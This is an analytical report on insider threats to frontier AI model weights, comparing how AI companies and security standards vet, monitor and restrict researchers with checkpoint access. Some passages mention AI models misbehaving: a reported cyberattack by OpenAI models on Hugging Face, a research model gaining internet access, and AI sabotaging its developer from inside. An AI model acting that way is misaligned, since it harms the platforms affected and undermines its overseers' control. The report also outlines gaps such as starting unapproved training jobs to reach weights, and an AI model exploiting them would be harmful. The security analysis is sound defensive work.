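Hamre argued that a laboratory should trust any scientist it clears and then verify that trust periodically, in ways that are "transparent, unobtrusive, and selective". A log of checkpoint access fits that description much better than a polygraph. If an outsider hijacks an honest researcher's account, the log and a failed confirmation call may also help show that the researcher didn't copy the checkpoint. Applying the same rules to executives would make the controls look less like an accusation against researchers. Someone who finds any checking insulting will still object, but a company can't recognise a hijacked account without checking.

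### Recruitment and the pathogen laboratories

Top AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. A researcher with that much bargaining power could move to a company with fewer restrictions. Losing a few such people might hurt a company more than slightly slowing everyone's work. Biologists made a similar argument when the US government considered stricter vetting.

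In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five of them. New laws then required every organisation that held certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government. Anyone with access had to give fingerprints and pass checks against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. In 2008, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of an Army disease laboratory, was responsible for the attacks. If so, the attacker was an insider, and officials had reason to ask whether database checks were enough.

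The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory body, advised against a national personnel reliability programme in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The programme was the main proposal, and it resembled the one for nuclear weapons staff that RAND adapts at SL4. It could have added psychological tests, medical examinations, credit checks, polygraphs and continuous monitoring.

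The board feared that talented young scientists would choose fields with fewer rules and that some research would move abroad. It also thought that strict vetting might isolate researchers from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely. It found little evidence that the extra tests could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can detect a major mental illness but are much worse at detecting harmful intent. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" because the staff ranged from graduate students to senior professors, whose finances naturally differ. Credit checks would have the same problem at an AI company that employs both new graduates and multimillionaires.

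The board predicted problems with recruitment but didn't measure them. It also had little hard evidence for its preferred remedy, a stronger culture of responsibility. It recommended this because the people it consulted kept saying that engaged leaders and close teams were the best defence against insiders. That is plausible, but the board tested neither this claim nor the programme it rejected.

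NSABB supported some tighter controls. It wanted regular checks of approved staff against terrorism watchlists, personal conversations with previous employers, and better training in how to report worrying behaviour. It also wanted the government to shorten the list of controlled pathogens or divide it by risk, because the same strict rules applied to pathogens that varied widely in danger. The National Research Council suggested considering mandatory drug tests only for people working with a highest-risk group of pathogens. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, a follow-up NSABB report discussed video monitoring and a two-person rule as potentially useful local measures.

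Model weights are easier to protect than pathogens. Most controlled pathogens occur in nature, so people could still get them elsewhere even if a laboratory were perfectly secure. A tiny sample can also grow into a large quantity, which makes it difficult to keep an accurate inventory. Frontier model weights don't occur in nature, and a company can automatically record every authorised copy. These differences strengthen the case for controlling the files, but they don't make psychological tests better at identifying thieves.

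Pathogen labs and frontier AI companies also differ as workplaces. Most pathogen research was unclassified, and much of it took place in universities that shared materials freely. The government had processed more than 31,000 applications for access. A frontier company already keeps secrets from its rivals and could limit raw checkpoint access to a few dozen people. It could also pay them extra, or let researchers decline raw access without harming their careers, which would have been harder for universities.

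Some researchers may even prefer a company that takes security seriously. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers, though safety in that sense covers much more than protecting model weights. There appear to be no published figures on how many AI researchers have refused or left a job because of security rules. Narrow controls can reduce the number who leave, but any control gives some researchers a reason to join a rival with looser rules.

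### Fairness to foreign-born staff

A screening rule that sounds fair can produce very unequal results. Screeners often look for foreign relatives, foreign travel and gaps in a person's records, all of which are more common among people born abroad. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 researchers were born in the United States and 400 elsewhere, and both groups are equally loyal. If screeners flag 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, 40 of the 52 people flagged will be foreign-born. A manager who sees only the list of people flagged may wrongly conclude that foreign-born staff are the greater risk and screen them harder.

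Governments have also excluded people by nationality. The pathogen laws barred nationals of countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent US residents. In 2002, Hamre criticised a draft Defense Department rule that would have stopped noncitizens from administering unclassified computer systems deemed "sensitive", a term the draft didn't clearly define. A similar rule for AI companies would shut noncitizens out of much frontier research if it counted researchers with raw checkpoint access as administrators.

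Defenders of screening can point out that some of these factors matter, since relatives abroad can make an employee easier to extort. But NSABB noted that having foreign contacts doesn't necessarily mean a person would give in to coercion. It recommended screening foreign researchers as rigorously as American ones and keeping the process quick enough that it doesn't hinder recruitment.

Better design can remove much of the unfairness. An output limit or a rule requiring two people to approve a copy applies to everyone, regardless of where they were born. A company that screens individuals can tell them why it refused access and let someone independent review the decision. Appeals sometimes expose mistakes, though they can't fill the gaps in some countries' records. Under the pathogen rules, the government rejected 192 applicants, 58 appealed, and 22 won, according to the National Research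 Council.

### Noticing and reporting safety problems

Employees can't report a danger they aren't allowed to see. Suppose a researcher finds that a new checkpoint deceives its testers. In an open company, the researcher might mention it in a group chat, and someone from another team might recognise the same fault in an older model. In a company with strict compartments, perhaps eight people know that the checkpoint exists, and all of them answer to a manager who wants to release it. Monitoring also makes it easier to trace an employee who complains, and the fear of being traced may stop people from complaining at all.

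This fear became a public issue at OpenAI in October 2026, just after the company fired three members of its safety staff, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a cyberattack by its models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

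Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three fired team members published a letter saying the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak" up. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information, but it didn't disclose the details or link the firings to METR.

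Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for working too openly with an auditor. That uncertainty is harmful because other employees don't know which conduct would get them fired. A company could reduce it by giving written reasons and allowing an independent appeal.

The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. If she is right, just-in-time access would have protected both her and the executive.

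Secrecy rules can also make it harder for employees to know where to take a concern. In 2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found that five of six AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, assessed only whether the policies were public, not whether they worked. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Meta to strengthen its whistleblower protections and bring its culture into line with its policy.

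AIWI has since surveyed frontier-lab staff about what stops them from speaking up, but the results don't appear to be public. In the survey instructions, AIWI tells anyone reading on a work device to switch to another one. This precaution is sensible and would be even more necessary on a monitored workstation.

Security can coexist with whistleblower reporting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in their level 2 security measures, alongside encryption and staff training. NSABB recommended confidential reporting, protection against malicious reports, and a clear alternative route for complaints about senior people. An AI company could apply the same ideas to checkpoints. An employee would send the checkpoint's name and the worrying test result to a reviewer who already had permission to examine both, so no weights would have to leave the protected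 environment. Searching the logs to identify an employee who had raised a concern would require approval from someone outside that employee's chain of command.

Some security measures are harder to reconcile with reporting concerns to regulators. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps", false information that a company plants to trace leaks. These could expose an employee who contacted a regulator as easily as one who sold secrets. A researcher might also waste weeks on a planted result.

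A reporting channel is also useless if nobody can notice the problem. Most employees can notice problems without raw checkpoint access, so a company can let many people query a new model while letting very few copy it. But a few safety reviewers would still need to see inside every compartment, and the level 5 ban on working across the most sensitive compartments would prevent that. If a company exempted them, their accounts would be among the most valuable for an outsider to hijack, so they should work under full administrator-grade controls.

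## How AI companies and published standards classify researchers

Frontier AI companies publish little about which employees can access their weights. The rules they do describe mostly sort people by access rather than job title, which puts researchers and administrators in the same group. In most documents, people in that group face stricter controls. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also didn't promise that its security standard would stop them from stealing a model.

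### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy that it revises often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect on 14 May, included a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

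Anthropic divided insiders into two groups in a footnote. Basic insiders had no access, even temporary, to "systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insiders had persistent access to those systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but its standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

"Sophisticated" here described a person's access, not their skill. A new researcher who could request a checkpoint counted as a sophisticated insider, as did the storage system's administrator, while an expert hacker in the finance department counted as a basic insider. The sophisticated group included people who could request access but never had, so replacing permanent permissions with just-in-time access wouldn't have moved anyone out of it. Anthropic could have made the group smaller only by letting fewer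 people request access.

This classification is close to what the argument from equal power calls for, because it is based on who could take the model rather than on job title. But in that argument the classification is a reason for stricter controls, whereas Anthropic used it to limit what it promised in its standard. Anthropic could meet the standard even if one of the excluded employees could steal the weights, though the exclusion didn't exempt these employees from any particular control.

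### Anthropic's reasons and Ryan Greenblatt's criticism

In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in the current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a reason for each kind of model the standard covered:

- For models that could help people make weapons, the main danger was that many users would gain access to a version without safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model didn't change the risk much.
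- For models that could replace an entry-level researcher, the main danger was that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The first reason is more convincing when a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer than when the thief posts it online. In 2023, a single leak made Meta's LLaMA publicly available. The number of people who could leak a model affects how likely a leak is, but not how far the model spreads afterwards.

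Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change soon after Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Greenblatt doubted that the excluded group was small, because Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. The phrase might cover everyone who worked with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

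Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised criminals, whom the standard did cover, if it wasn't protected against its own staff, since criminals often get in by hijacking an employee's account.

This objection is strong but not decisive, because some controls, such as confirmation calls, work much better against intruders than against disloyal staff. A company with poor protection against its own staff could therefore still be well protected against hijacked accounts. But it would have to rely on secure computers and confirmation checks, and if those failed, nothing else in the standard would necessarily stop a theft.

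Greenblatt's third objection was that ASL-3 had to be good enough until a model reached the next threshold. That threshold included AI that dramatically accelerated AI progress, so ASL-3 could apply to very powerful models just short of it. A rival or a hostile state could gain a great deal by stealing such a model, even if Anthropic was right that the weakest models under the standard were not worth protecting from insiders.

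Anthropic changed the policy about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The timing made Greenblatt wonder whether the company had failed to meet the old standard and lowered it to avoid breaking its own rules. Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

Greenblatt also pointed out that employees who understand security can judge the company's by asking how easily they could take the weights themselves. Under the new wording, a researcher who found an easy way to do it could no longer cite that as proof that the company was breaking its policy.

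Greenblatt thought the weaker standard defensible for models that might help amateurs make weapons, and said that other companies had made worse security commitments.

### Whether data-centre partners count as insiders

A second dispute began in late 2025 over who counted as an insider. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but a critic argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the servers and extract the weights. If so, Anthropic was breaking its own policy, unless employees of the data-centre companies also counted as "sophisticated insiders".

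In reply, a senior security executive at Anthropic said the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Another Anthropic employee thought "insider" included people at partner companies who were authorised to access the weights. On this reading, the standard still required protection against partner staff who could physically reach a server but lacked that authorisation, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

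However, that employee had understood the footnote to mean authorised access to the weights, and couldn't explain why it referred to access to systems that process the weights. The two phrases can describe very different numbers of people. The critic thought the broadest reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but gave no figure.

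A defender of cloud security said that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, could read a customer's data. A critic replied that a skilled team with unlimited time at the machine could probably defeat such protections. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 supports the critic's general point, but nobody has shown that it would work against the servers that run Claude.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval for access. If the employee's reading is correct, Anthropic's standard covered a data-centre administrator without authorised access to the weights but not an Anthropic researcher who had it.

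### What Anthropic's current policy requires

The footnote is no longer in the policy. Anthropic rewrote the document in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. That version doesn't contain the old list of attackers that the standard covered or left out. Anthropic says that specific lists of controls proved too rigid for future models. It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems, and which attackers that argument should address.

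For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It explicitly mentions insiders at a higher threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI is doing the research. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

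Anthropic recommends that, at that point, every frontier developer be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring for everyone, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees". Anthropic separately recommends security against theft roughly at RAND's SL4, which has strict rules for insiders.

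These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It does plan to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. The logs would cover both researchers and administrators.

The industry recommendations in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cover insiders, but Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025, which weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders. The blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, is therefore generous.

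### Which of Anthropic's controls reach researchers

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and described four in detail. All of them affect researchers, though not equally:

| Control | How it works | Which researchers it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights | Anyone working in those environments |
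| Two-party authorisation | Requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and then expires | Anyone who needs access to the weights |
| Software control | Blocks unapproved programs on company devices | Everyone, like other staff |
| Change management | Requires extra reviews for some changes, signed code and a team responsible for each critical part | Anyone who edits the most sensitive code |

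Two-party authorisation is the clearest example of equal treatment. Anthropic applies it to "any employee needing access to model weights", with no lighter version for researchers. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say whether a researcher needs approval to start a training job that opens the weights, or only to open the files directly. If the job runs without approval and the researcher can edit its code, they could use it to access the weights without a second person's approval.

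The limits on outgoing data could do more to stop an authorised researcher, but Anthropic called them preliminary in May 2025. It expected them to become strict enough to make stealing the weights without detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't that strict yet. The company hasn't published the data rate it allows.

These measures subject researchers to many of the controls that organisations apply to administrators, including temporary permissions, second-person approval, monitoring and restricted software. However, the controls Anthropic described in detail do not include dedicated workstations or restricted browsing.

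In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic also said it would give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights" and remove permanent high-level access to the weights. It therefore intended to reduce the number of people who needed direct access and to control those who kept it. The 2025 description covers temporary access in detail but doesn't report how many researchers had moved to the new tools.

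Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own AI models, so a control first justified by the risk from people now has to work against AI agents too.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI described its controls on researchers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Staff requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the people authorised to approve it. Access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. The research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses. The approval rules depended on what someone wanted to open, so a researcher and an administrator asking for the same weights would both have needed approval.

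Blocking unapproved addresses would stop a researcher from sending a checkpoint to a private cloud account. Without a separate limit on the amount of data, the researcher could still send a large amount to an approved address whose contents they could also read from outside.

That description is now more than two years old, and OpenAI has since become stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. OpenAI introduced these measures after a research model gained limited internet access, so they mainly restrict models and training jobs. Cutting off the internet could also make it harder for a researcher to send weights out through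 a training job, if the block covers the researcher's own code.

At one of the higher security levels in Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), people outside the core research team could not open raw model files on their own authority without an exception. At the next level, everyone who worked with the model had to use a hardened workstation with extra logging. The company thus treated core researchers as a trusted group at the first of these levels, but proposed something close to an administrator's workstation for them when the risk was greater.

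Google DeepMind later replaced these levels with references to RAND's. The September 2025 version of its framework recommends security roughly at SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND left insiders out of SL2, so the framework recommends protection against disloyal researchers for a model that greatly accelerates AI research, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. These recommendations are minimums, so Google DeepMind may do more in practice.

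Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), only a core research team can access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts can access a critical-risk model. Meta doesn't specify the size of either group or describe special controls for their members. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal a model, but it doesn't protect against a disloyal member of the core team.

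### The SL5 Task Force's tiers and NIST's overlays

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the most developed classification, which sorts positions into five sensitivity levels. Vetting, monitoring and security duties become stricter as a position's access to covered models and critical security systems increases. A researcher whose work requires a covered model would therefore rank above one who uses only less capable models, even if both have the same job title.

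Anthropic divided people into two groups, and its definition put a researcher who could request one checkpoint for an afternoon in the same group as an administrator with permanent access to all of them. With five levels, a company can treat the two differently while still recognizing that the researcher poses a risk. But more levels also require more decisions about where each position belongs, and someone has to update those decisions whenever a researcher changes projects.

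NIST is developing "overlays" that select and adapt controls from its general catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 proposal included an overlay for AI developers and others for organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI or AI agents. The proposal didn't create a separate class for developers who can read model weights.

NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI recommends least privilege for direct access to models. It also suggests protecting weights with measures such as approval by several people and isolated networks. These measures protect the files from anyone who might open them, so they would apply to researchers, even though researchers don't fit NIST's definition of a privileged user well.

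### The rules side by side

| Document | Basis of classification | Are researchers included? | Main controls named | Threats left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Access to systems that process weights | Yes, if they have access or can request it | Data limits, two-party authorisation, software control, change management | Insiders with such access, and those working for a state |
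| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Model capability; recommendations cover insiders at the highest threshold | Yes, up to the most privileged staff | ASL-3 protections, and logs of all critical AI development | No list of excluded insiders |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2026 | The resource requested; later, also the model's stage | Yes, when they request weights | Several approvers, expiring access, isolated training | None stated |
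| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Model capability, using RAND's levels | As possible thieves, from SL3 | Those in RAND's benchmarks | Insiders at SL2 |
| Meta, 2025 | Model risk and membership of a small group | Yes, as the people allowed access | Restricted access, protection against theft | None stated |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 draft | Access to covered models and critical systems | Yes, at five levels | Vetting, monitoring, two-person work, weight enclaves | None based on job |
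| NIST, 2025 proposal | Type of AI use | Only as AI developers in general | Controls adapted from NIST's catalogue | None stated |

None of these documents exempts researchers from controls because of their job. They differ more on how capable a model must be before the company has to protect it from its own staff. Of the company documents, only Google DeepMind's 2024 framework clearly proposed special workstations for the people who develop models.

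A blank in the "threats left out" column isn't evidence of better protection, because the company may never have described which insiders it can stop. Critics then have much less to dispute than they did with Anthropic, which drew criticism partly because it stated an exclusion publicly.

### What outsiders can't check

None of the company documents described here gives the most important number, which is how many people have raw access to each frontier model. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's excluded group was "relatively small", whether Meta's core team has 20 members or 500, or whether any company keeps within RAND's suggested caps.

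Even a published number could mislead, because with just-in-time access there is more than one correct way to count who has access. Suppose 300 employees can request access to the weights, each does so twice a month, and each permission lasts eight hours. That is 4,800 hours of access in a 720-hour month, so on average about seven people have access at any moment. The company could truthfully report seven people with current access, or 300 who had access that month. The first number shows how many accounts an intruder could use immediately. The second is more relevant to disloyal staff, since any of the 300 could wait until they next had access.

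Outsiders also don't know how well the controls work. An approver who accepts every request within seconds adds little security, but no company appears to publish how many requests its approvers refuse. The companies don't report how many employees can bypass the rules either. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some existed even after the new standard took effect.

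Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. An attacker could use a list of approvers to choose targets, or the exact limit on outgoing data to plan a theft that stayed just below it. But knowing how many people can request access, but not their names, would help an attacker very little.

Independent reviewers could check information that a company can't safely publish. Anthropic now requires at least one outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees an almost complete version and may publish criticism, including a judgment on whether the omissions were reasonable. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

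Those reviews cover a company's whole risk analysis, and a reviewer could approve it without checking who can open a checkpoint. A narrower test would be more informative if the reviewer compared the list of people allowed to request weights with the system's actual permissions, then used an ordinary researcher's account to try to move a harmless file the size of a checkpoint out of the system.
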